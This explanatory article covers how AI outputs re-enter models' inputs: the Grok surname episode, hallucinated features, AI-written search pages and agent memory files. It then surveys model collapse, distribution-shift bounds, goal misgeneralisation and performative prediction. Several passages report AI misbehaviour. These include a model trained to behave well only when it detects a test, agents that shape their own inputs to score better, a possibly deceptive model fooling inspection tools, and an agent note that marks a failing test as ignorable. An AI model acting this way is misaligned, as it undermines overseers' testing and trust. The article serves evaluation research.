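# Testing AI models for a world changed by their own earlier outputs

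## How a model's outputs become part of its later surroundings

In addition to the question a person types, a language model may use web search results, the files of a software project or notes from an earlier session to compose its reply. A growing share of this material is machine-written, meaning that an AI model produced all or most of it, and some of it comes from the same model that now reads it. A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs change what that model or its successor later receives as input. The loop matters for testing before release because the tests draw on the world as it was before the new model began adding to it.

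An episode at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows such a loop on a small scale. On 8 July 2025 the company's chatbot Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) identifies the version as Grok 3. Musk replaced it with Grok 4 the next day, a change the company had planned before the posts. When users then asked Grok 4 for its surname, with no other text, it consistently replied "Hitler", according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

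xAI explained the answer on 15 July, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet for one, and as Willison (2025) quotes the company, the searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The model answered from what it found. This is xAI's own account of the mechanism, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported it as the company's claim. The dates do not depend on xAI's word, though. No test that xAI ran before 8 July could have included those posts, because nobody had written them yet, and a week later they were shaping the answers of a new model.

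Chatbots had picked up bad language from their surroundings before. In 2016, Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into making racist statements within 24 hours of its release, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The outburst of 8 July happened partly in the same way. In an apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, whose instructions led Grok to follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The trouble in both cases began with what people wrote, but in the surname answers Grok picked up its own earlier words.

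Developers use pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before release, to predict how it will behave in use and spot problems early. The prediction is only as good as the match between the test inputs and the deployment environment, which is everything a model in use reads or acts on (code, pages, search results, files, people's requests). Statisticians call a mismatch between the inputs at training or testing and the inputs in use a distribution shift. Most such shifts have causes unrelated to AI, such as a new tax law. The shift behind the surname answers came from the product itself, and to anticipate shifts like that, a developer has to know how a model's outputs get back into its deployment environment.

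### Four return paths

All the paths lead to the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, whatever the model's tools have fetched, and the reply so far. New text in the window can change a finished model's reply, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. An agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, chooses much of the text in its window by picking which files to open and which searches to run.

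Software projects keep their code in a repository, a shared store of files with a record of every change. A coding agent starts a task by searching the repository and reading the files that look relevant. It then writes a change and runs the test suite, the project's collection of automatic checks on whether the code does what it should. If the checks pass and a reviewer accepts the change, the new code enters the repository, and the next agent reads it, like the older code, as an example of how the project does things. Suppose the first agent overlooked an existing function for reading dates and wrote another. The next agent finds both, and whichever it copies becomes more common. If both functions are correct, the test suite won't catch the duplication. Agents also write tests, and an agent that misunderstands a task can write a test based on the same misunderstanding, which the faulty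 code will then pass.

**Pages reached through search.** Retrieval is the step in which a system looks up documents and places them in the model's input. Answering from those documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A model's output can enter this process when a site publishes it, a search index adds the page, and a later query retrieves it. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes an example. Its author asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for news about search engines and got details of a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's rankings that never happened. Both citations led to AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. The author found that ChatGPT and Google's own AI search features would also describe the update confidently.

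The author's working theory is that one AI-written article invents a detail, sites with automated content pipelines rewrite it, and the copies then pass for independent confirmation when a retrieval system collects them. The author observed the invented citations, but the chain of copying behind them is a plausible guess. The last step, from web page to chatbot answer, can be very fast. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that a journalist published a made-up blog post declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots were citing it as fact within 24 hours. Because a person wrote the post, the example shows how quickly a new page can reach an answer, but nothing specific to machine-written text. Corrections seem less dependable. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several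 models about fake content and false claims in circulation, and got misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles on them.

**Files an agent leaves for itself.** An agent loses the contents of its context window when a session ends, so it writes down what it will need to continue the work later. A memory file holds notes for its own later sessions. An instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing directions that the agent reads at the start of work, and agents can draft or amend these too. This path is the shortest because the agent reads its own saved text in the next session, possibly without any person having seen it. For example, an agent might see a test fail because the network was down and note that the test is unreliable and safe to ignore. A later session reads the note without knowing about the network outage, so it skips the test even when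 the test would have caught a real failure.

People and firms can adapt to a model's outputs. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how this happened at Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that musicians can play back and edit. Screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began to appear in the site's error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters, which the site's scanner had never supported. Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, then tried ChatGPT himself and found it telling people to create a Soundslice account and import tablature there to hear it played. The company considered putting disclaimers all over the site, but instead built an importer and changed the wording in its scanning system to tell users about it.

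ChatGPT's statement was false when users first read it and became true because enough of them acted on it. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* used the phrase "gaslight driven development" for this. Holovaty knew of no earlier case and had mixed feelings about his own. Such changes can make a test's answer key out of date. A test of factual accuracy written at the start of 2025 would have been right to mark the claim that Soundslice imports ASCII tablature as an error. If testers used the same key after July, the test would penalise a correct answer, even if the model had not changed.

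### Retraining on model output is a separate problem

Much of the research on models and their own outputs concerns training new models on text generated by older ones. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare cases disappear first. Later the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

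In the simplest version, each model reproduces exactly the frequencies in *M* samples drawn from the previous model. An event with probability *q* is missing from those samples with probability (1 − *q*)^*M*, or about 37% for a one-in-a-thousand event and a thousand samples. Once the event is missing, the new model gives it probability zero, and no later generation can bring it back. After enough generations, only one outcome remains.

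Shumailov and colleagues also tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on a standard set of Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on its predecessor's output. Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text, was 34 for the model trained on the Wikipedia text. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later rounds included none of the original data. When each round included a random 10% of that data, the damage was minor.

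That last result already hints at the reply. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier studies mostly let each generation's data replace the previous data, whereas on the real web new text piles up beside the old. They trained series of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. Under replacement, error on unseen stories rose with every generation. When each new batch joined the pile, error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment bears on the shape of the loop more than on human prose against machine prose.)

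Their analysis of a simple linear model explains the contrast. Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, the batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training data, and its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however long the process runs. In practice, however, the error of one type of image model kept rising even under accumulation, though much more slowly.

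*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. That paper finds that a mixture performs worse than an equal amount of purely real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit, so both can be right. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing meanings of "model collapse", notes that when data accumulates, the real share falls towards zero but error stays bounded. A guaranteed share of real data is therefore enough to prevent runaway error, but not strictly required. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) repeats the warning that even a small proportion of synthetic data can trigger collapse, and also lists accumulating real data among the remedies.

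Whoever is right, all of this work is about weights that change. A model's reply depends on its weights, θ, and on the contents of its context window, *c*. Model collapse is a change in θ from one generation to the next, by way of the training data. In the four return paths θ stays where it is and *c* changes, because part of what the model reads today is what some model wrote yesterday. The subject here is this case, a finished model that reads model output while in use. (Answers can narrow through retrieval alone, without any retraining.)

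Testers need to study retraining on model outputs and reading them in use differently. A developer chooses when to retrain a model and can filter the data first. Grok 4, however, was answering from the July posts within a week, and according to xAI this required only a search. Including human text in the training set, the usual protection against collapse, does not control which pages a search returns. Reading in use is much easier to study, because a tester can vary what one finished model reads without training ten generations. The same text can cause both problems. The invented Google update, for example, may appear in search results today and in a training set next year.

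### Whose outputs come back

"Its own outputs" is a loose phrase, because the model that reads an output may not be the one that wrote it. An agent's memory file is usually written and read by the same model, but Grok 4 found text written by a predecessor. The blog posts about the imaginary update could have come from any model. Once Soundslice had built its importer, the facts had changed for every company's assistant, including any that had never made the claim.

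Material the candidate model wrote itself is the easiest to produce for a test, since the developer can let the model work for a while and then give it the results. It may also be the riskiest kind, because a model that overlooked a mistake while writing could well overlook it again while reading. A test that used someone else's text would not reveal this problem.

A predecessor's outputs already exist, so a developer can collect them before release. They are especially hazardous when the old and new versions share a name. To address this in July 2025, xAI instructed Grok that its answers must not stem from the "stated beliefs of past Grok", among others, and separately told it to avoid searching the web or X when a question concerned its own identity, behaviour or preferences. These instructions may well stop the answers about its surname, but they don't protect against an unsigned web page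 or a function in a repository, where the model has no sign that an earlier version wrote the text.

Competing models' outputs are the hardest to plan for. A developer can sample them by querying those models, but cannot control how many reach the web or when their character changes. A competitor's release can alter a model's surroundings even when the model's own developer has changed nothing, so a developer that re-tests only after its own releases will miss the change.

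## What a passed test shows once the surroundings change

A clean test record shows how a model behaved on the inputs tested. Deployment adds kinds of inputs that the tests lacked, such as a repository written entirely by agents, and the record doesn't settle how the model will behave on those. Ideally, developers would judge a model by its aims, since people could trust a model with sound aims even in untested surroundings. But a trained model's aims lie somewhere in billions of weights, and no method yet reads them out reliably, so developers judge by behaviour instead.

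*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses the term stationarity for the assumption that tests and use are similar enough to bring out the same behaviour. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what a tester can still conclude when a model reacts to signs that it is in a test. If two models with different aims would produce the same spread of results on a test, a tester cannot tell them apart from those results, so a pass only narrows the model down to the set of models that would have passed.

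Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that such a model can exist. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing without the signal. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the fault in deliberately, the example shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests are still good at finding faults.

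### How much a clean record can rule out

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests drawn from the same mix of inputs that it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were *p*, it would pass them all with probability (1 − *p*)^10,000. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The tests have to be independent, because 10,000 rewordings of 100 scenarios may provide little more information than 100 tests, for which the limit is about 3%.

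Now suppose that environment drift, meaning change over time in the deployment environment, brings in a new kind of input that makes up 1% of the total. The old bound still covers the other 99%. For the new inputs the tests give no bound at all, so the worst case is that the model fails on every one:

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103, or 1.03%.

The bound is now about 34 times higher, and nearly all of the new bound comes from the untested 1%. More tests of the old kind would barely help, since even a million without a failure would leave the bound at 1.0003%. Three hundred tests of the new kind without a failure would limit the failure rate on that kind to 1% and lower the overall bound to about 0.04%. Because this total relies on two separate 95% bounds both holding, the confidence in it is at least 90%. A tester who can guess what the new inputs will look like should use the next few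 hundred tests on them.

The general version uses a loss, a score for how bad an outcome is, running from 0 to 1. Write *P* for the mix of inputs in the tests and *Q* for the mix in use. Then

average loss under *Q* ≤ average loss under *P* + TV(*P*, *Q*),

where TV is the total variation distance. To find it, take any set of inputs, such as "Python files with no human author", and compare how often each mix produces a member of that set. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any set can show, which is also how *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains it in words. For failure rates the bound follows at once. The inputs on which the model fails are themselves such a set, so their share cannot grow by more than the distance. In the example, the set with the largest difference is the new kind of input, which goes from 0% to 1%, and 0.0003 + 0.01 gives 1.03%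 again. If the loss can be as high as *B*, the distance is multiplied by *B*.

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits the simple form of this bound to a 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues. When *P* and *Q* describe only inputs, the bound also assumes that the correct response to each input doesn't change. Soundslice's importer broke that assumption by changing a correct answer. The bound in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* adds a term for such changes.

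The distance is a poor practical measure. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that it tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from samples. Suppose every file in use had a comment naming the agent that wrote it, and no test file did. The distance would be 1, and the bound would allow the model to fail on every input, even if the comment did not affect its behaviour. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* calls the bound over-pessimistic because it lets the errors fall anywhere, including exactly on the new inputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether the errors do fall there.

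### Skills that carry over when the goal does not

Some of the clearest experiments come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). In their first game, CoinRun, an agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same points in training, so nobody could tell from the training scores which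 one the agent had learned.

Another of their games rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added cases in which the agent changed its own surroundings. One agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When it ran for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. A 25-step test would not have revealed this, because the agent needed more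 time to create the conditions in which it went wrong. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had already experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved properly.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and scored far below random play, even though it could observe its own losses.

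All of these were small game-playing agents, and Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the results give little idea of how likely the fault is. But it arises from a very ordinary condition, in which some feature of the surroundings stays fixed through training and testing and the learned behaviour comes to depend on it. Shah and colleagues' examples of fixed features include the absence of a pandemic and of a major war. Until a few years ago, another was arguably that humans wrote nearly everything a model read.

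Language models can have the same fault, at least when researchers build it in. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, two ways of responding. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A-labelled questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero. In another version, which used years as labels, training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who checked only the current year's tasks would have seen steady improvement.

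### What a machine-written world could set off

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested much more capable models, without training any faults into them. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports into the context window, then asked 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. They presented the same advice either as earlier replies for the model to continue or as documents to consult. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, broadly harmful answers were about 30 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as earlier replies. When it appeared as documents, under 1% of answers were harmful. But when the researchers added an instruction to continue in the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from zero to 68%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two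 presentations.

This matters when the surroundings contain many examples of bad practice. Developers commonly tell coding agents to follow a project's existing conventions, and if careless agents set those conventions, the instruction encourages later agents to copy them. Liu and colleagues used advice rather than code, so applying their result to repositories is an inference. *History Anchors* (2026) offers some support for it, finding that unsafe earlier actions in the context, combined with an instruction to stay consistent, can steer models towards unsafe choices.

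Models could also behave differently when they can recognise text as a copy's. In the same study, xAI's Grok 4.1 was given the reckless financial advice and told to continue. It gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time when the advice appeared as its own earlier replies, and less than 2% of the time when a tool returned the same advice. Gemini followed the advice in both cases. So apparent authorship can change behaviour, but how much depends on the model. For Grok, a system that replays old sessions as the model's own turns would seem riskier than one that fetches notes from a file. Models also tend to prefer their own text, but these experiments used explicit role labels, so they don't show whether recognising a copy's style in unlabelled text would have a similar effect.

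The third possibility, **no sign of human readers**, rests on argument. In some projects, agents may soon write the task descriptions, the code and the reviews. A model that learned to be careful in conversations with people might take less care where nobody appears to be reading, much as the CoinRun agent did well only while the coin stayed in its usual place. Models can sometimes notice that they are being tested, so they could plausibly notice the absence of people too. The amount of text in the context may also matter. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that models' stated beliefs and behaviour shift as material builds up in the context window.

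### Why the record may be worth more than the bound

The 1.03% figure assumes that the model fails on every new input, which would be extraordinary. If it instead failed on 3 in 1,000 of them, ten times the old bound, the overall failure rate would be about 3.3 in 10,000, and hardly anyone would notice the change. Whether real models come closer to this case or to the worst one depends on how well good behaviour transfers to new inputs, and experiments have given conflicting results on that.

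*SIGMA* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It trained a model on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, using a written specification of how the model should behave. On a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents in multi-step tasks, the misalignment rate fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, although the training contained no such tasks. However, one variant of the training made the model more harmful on another agent benchmark than it had been before. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier case in which standard training on human feedback corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

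Safety may also transfer less well than ability. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) found that changing the form of an input without changing its meaning left models about as useful but substantially increased safety failures. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored risks, using a simulated quadcopter and a language model doing customer-relations work. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but they copied the safe one considerably less well on new tasks.

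Their explanation is that the safe way to do a task depends on the task's details in a more complicated way than the best way does when safety is ignored. For a simple class of control problems, they prove that once safety counts, a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the best action. So a tester who sees a model working well on agent-written code should not assume that its caution has carried over too.

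Even when behaviour changes, it can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, nearly all of which were new combinations. A simple ranking of the objects for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would usually choose in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Each agent's training history also helped predict its preferences. These results are promising for forecasting behaviour, although a maze with two objects is very different from a software project.

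Some remedies require only small changes. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Liu and colleagues added a system message marking the inserted text as untrusted evidence, which cut the rate of harmful answers from 40–56% to none in 105. Both remedies depend on knowing which feature of the surroundings will cause trouble. Shah and colleagues say that anticipating all the relevant variety before deployment is a core difficulty.

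Inspecting a model's internals might get round that difficulty because it could reveal why the model behaves well. Santos-Grueiro argues that testers need such evidence to distinguish models that behave alike in tests. So far this is more an argument for doing the research than a result. Shah and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might deceive the inspection tools too. Liu and colleagues tried to steer a model's behaviour through its internal representations and report a negative result, so their evidence about the effect still comes from observing the models' behaviour.

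## Modelling a world that responds to the model

A bound based on total variation distance takes *Q*, the mix of inputs in use, as given. In a feedback loop, *Q* depends partly on which model the developer releases. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical theory of this dependence. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it performs the act. A performative prediction changes the thing it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

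The theory describes a model by its parameters, θ, and adds one new object, the distribution map *D*(θ), which gives the mix of data that results from deploying θ. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's loss on a data point *z*, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) when *z* comes from *D*(θ).

The difficulty is that θ appears twice, so a new model changes both the outputs and the data used to score them. Performative risk measures how well a candidate does on the data that follow its own release, whereas an ordinary pre-release test uses data shaped by earlier models or by none.

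A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the deployed model induces. Retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself induce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that stability is much easier to check. Checking stability takes data from one deployment, while checking optimality depends on how the world would have responded to models that nobody released.

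### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. In the idealised version, the developer deploys a model θ, waits for the data to become *D*(θ), fits the best model to that data, deploys the new model and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if three constants have the right relationship.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance *r* apart, the data distributions they produce are at most ε*r* apart. The theory measures this gap by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. A small shift in every outcome therefore counts as a small change, even though the total variation distance for the same shift could be as high as 1. The smoothness constant, β, limits how quickly the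 slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. The curvature, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters vary. If γ is above zero, the loss is strongly convex and has a single minimum.

By the theorem, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model if ε < γ/β. Suppose two starting models are *r* apart. The data they produce are at most ε*r* apart, and moving the data by some distance moves the best-fitting model by at most β/γ times that distance. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap by at most εβ/γ. This factor is below 1 when ε < γ/β, so repeated retraining shrinks the gap towards zero.

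For a worked example, let the model predict a single number, θ, and let the outcome then average 10 + εθ. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes a video platform with this kind of feedback, where a high forecast of watch time leads the platform to display a video more prominently. With squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 2, so the threshold for ε is 1. The best prediction for any set of data is their average, and each round of retraining gives

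θ (new) = 10 + εθ (old).

With ε = 0.5 and a starting prediction of 0, the next predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they tend to 20, where the average outcome is also 20 (10 + 0.5 × 20). With ε = 1.1, they are 10, 21 and 33.1, and they grow without limit. Each model in this second series matches the average of its training data, so a developer testing each version on the latest data would find nothing wrong. The error appears only after release, when the model that predicts 10 raises the average outcome to 21, and the error grows with each version.

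Just below the threshold, the prediction still converges, but so slowly that this is little help in practice. It comes within 0.1 of its final value in eight rounds at ε = 0.5, but takes 149 rounds to get that close at ε = 0.95, where the final value is 200.

Influence can also work against a prediction. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast self-fulfilling loops with self-negating ones, such as a hospital that predicts a patient's readmission and prevents it with extra care. If the average outcome were 10 − 0.5θ, retraining would give 10, 5 and 7.5, and eventually settle near 6.7. With 10 − 1.1θ, it would give 10, −1 and 11.1, swinging more widely each time. Retraining settles when the coefficient of θ has a magnitude below 1, whether the influence works for or against the prediction.

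### Strong influence, and what "stable" leaves out

Recent work by Hardt tries to get past the threshold by adding a penalty on large predictions. In the worked example, this divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, where δ is the size of the penalty. With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, retraining now converges to 25, but outcomes at that point average 37.5, so the model's predictions stay too low. Hardt accepts this kind of distortion because the method recovers the direction of the underlying signal rather than its size. That may be enough to rank videos, but it would be a poor way to estimate a failure rate.

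*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a random mixture of models instead. Above the threshold, finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete, so no efficient method for it is known. If the world responds in jumps, a stable model may not exist. For example, suppose the outcome is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then switches θ between 0 and 1 forever.

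A developer who used 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half would have an average squared error of 0.2601. The best single prediction for the resulting data, ½, would score 0.25, so the mixture is within about 0.01 of being stable. Farina and Perdomo prove, without assuming anything about *D*(θ), that a wide family of standard learning methods produces such mixtures. The methods only need to do about as well on average as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

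A model's stability doesn't show whether the resulting world is good. In the example with mean 10 + εθ, the stable and optimal points are the same, because the prediction matches the average outcome and the spread around that average doesn't depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the two points differ. A feature *X* is either 1 or −1, and a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The model predicts ½ + θ*X*, and its loss is the squared error. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

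With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads when *X* is 1, and the true chance is 75%. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%. Its predicted probability is less accurate, but its average error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

For γ-strongly convex losses, the stable and optimal points lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Weak influence (small ε) therefore keeps them close, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that a predictor can even be calibrated on the outcomes it induces while having the highest possible performative risk. Suppose that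 announcing a 50% chance made an event 50% likely, and announcing 90% made it 90% likely. Both forecasts would be calibrated, but their average squared errors would be 0.25 and 0.09, respectively. A developer could not determine which forecast to prefer by checking calibration after release.

### When training rewards a model for changing its inputs

The optimal coin predictor lowers its error partly by changing the coin it predicts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when ordinary training would lead a system to do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads to fewer collisions. But a system meant to improve its predictions might instead score well by making its inputs more predictable.

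The first experiment asked a learner to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero. The intended answer was zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one removed all the randomness from the other in the next round, so a worse prediction in one round made the next round easier. The second experiment was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent played against its own previous move. Defecting gained half a point immediately but lost a whole point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to count only immediate reward, so it should always have defected.

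Basic learning methods behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often gave up immediate performance to improve their future inputs. The reward had not changed, but the outer loop favoured learners that had happened to create easier conditions for themselves.

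Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs of the second test. An agent that usually repeats its moves tends to cooperate right after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This greatly reduced the problem in both tests but did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training had also increased the shift in users' interests.

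These were tiny systems in environments that the researchers had designed to reward the behaviour, so they don't show how common it is. They do suggest where to look for it in language models. A model trained to predict a fixed collection of text can't improve its score by influencing the text, because the text already exists. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks could benefit from influencing its inputs, because its earlier edits become its later inputs and its reward depends on both. Selection between versions might also encourage the behaviour. If a company repeatedly kept whichever version scored best in live use, it could end up favouring one that had made its surroundings easier to score well in. This is an extrapolation from the experiments, but a developer can check for it by testing whether a rise in scores persists on inputs that the model has not influenced.

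### Surroundings that move while the weights stay fixed

Perdomo and colleagues' distribution map has no memory, so *D*(θ) is the same whether θ is the first model released or the tenth. A repository does have a memory, since most of this month's code was there last month. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore replace the distribution map with a transition map,

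*d* (next) = Tr(*d* (now); θ),

in which the next state of the data depends on the current state and on the deployed model. This also describes a model with frozen weights. Nobody has to retrain θ for *d* to keep moving.

One of their examples is a world that adapts gradually. In each period, a share δ of the data responds to the current model and the rest stays as it was. If δ were 10% a month, 53% of the original mix would remain after six months and 28% after a year. The total variation distance from the surroundings at release could be as high as 0.72 after a year, which would make a bound that was useful on release day almost worthless.

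Brown and colleagues prove that if the model is fixed and the sensitivity is below 1, the data settle into a single final state, whatever state they start in. Sensitivity here measures how strongly the data respond to both the model and the previous data. At 1 or above, the data may never settle, even if the model stays the same.

Retraining needs a stricter condition, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, because each new model is fitted to changes that carry over into the next round. For squared error, the threshold for ε falls from 1 to ½. In the paper's example, the outcome moves to 1 + ε*d* + εθ, where *d* is the previous outcome and θ is the prediction. With ε = 0.6 and both the outcome and the prediction starting at 1, the outcome goes to 2.2, then 2.92, and settles at 4 if the developer leaves the model alone. If the developer retrains every round, it goes to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and never settles. Waiting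 for the outcome to settle before each retraining would not help, because it would settle at 4, then 8.5, then at increasingly higher values.

Freezing a model can prevent a runaway loop, but it doesn't keep the model accurate. In the frozen case, the model still predicts 1 when the outcome is 4. A steady score also doesn't prove that the model's surroundings have stopped changing. When Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adapted at different speeds, accuracy was usually high while the retrained models were still changing, well before they settled.

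Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the original theory assumes the world reaches equilibrium after some unspecified time. How long this takes is an empirical question. They suggest that traffic might adjust to a navigation system within hours, while borrowers could take years to adjust to a lending model. If a developer releases a new model every few months, the world may never reach equilibrium.

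### What carries over to language models

Some of the newest theory deals with language models. Hardt returns to model collapse and shows that the real share of the training data can shrink in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* rounds without doing harm, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study a router, which directs requests to language models and whose choices shape its own later training data. In both cases the weights change. The original theorem provides no guarantee for a finished model, for several reasons.

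A language model's loss is not convex in its weights, let alone strongly convex. Strong convexity matters even in simple cases. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, which is convex but has no curvature, where retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the model's influence is. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of difference in behaviour, because two networks with different weights can give identical answers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights, which is more realistic because users and repositories receive only a model's outputs.

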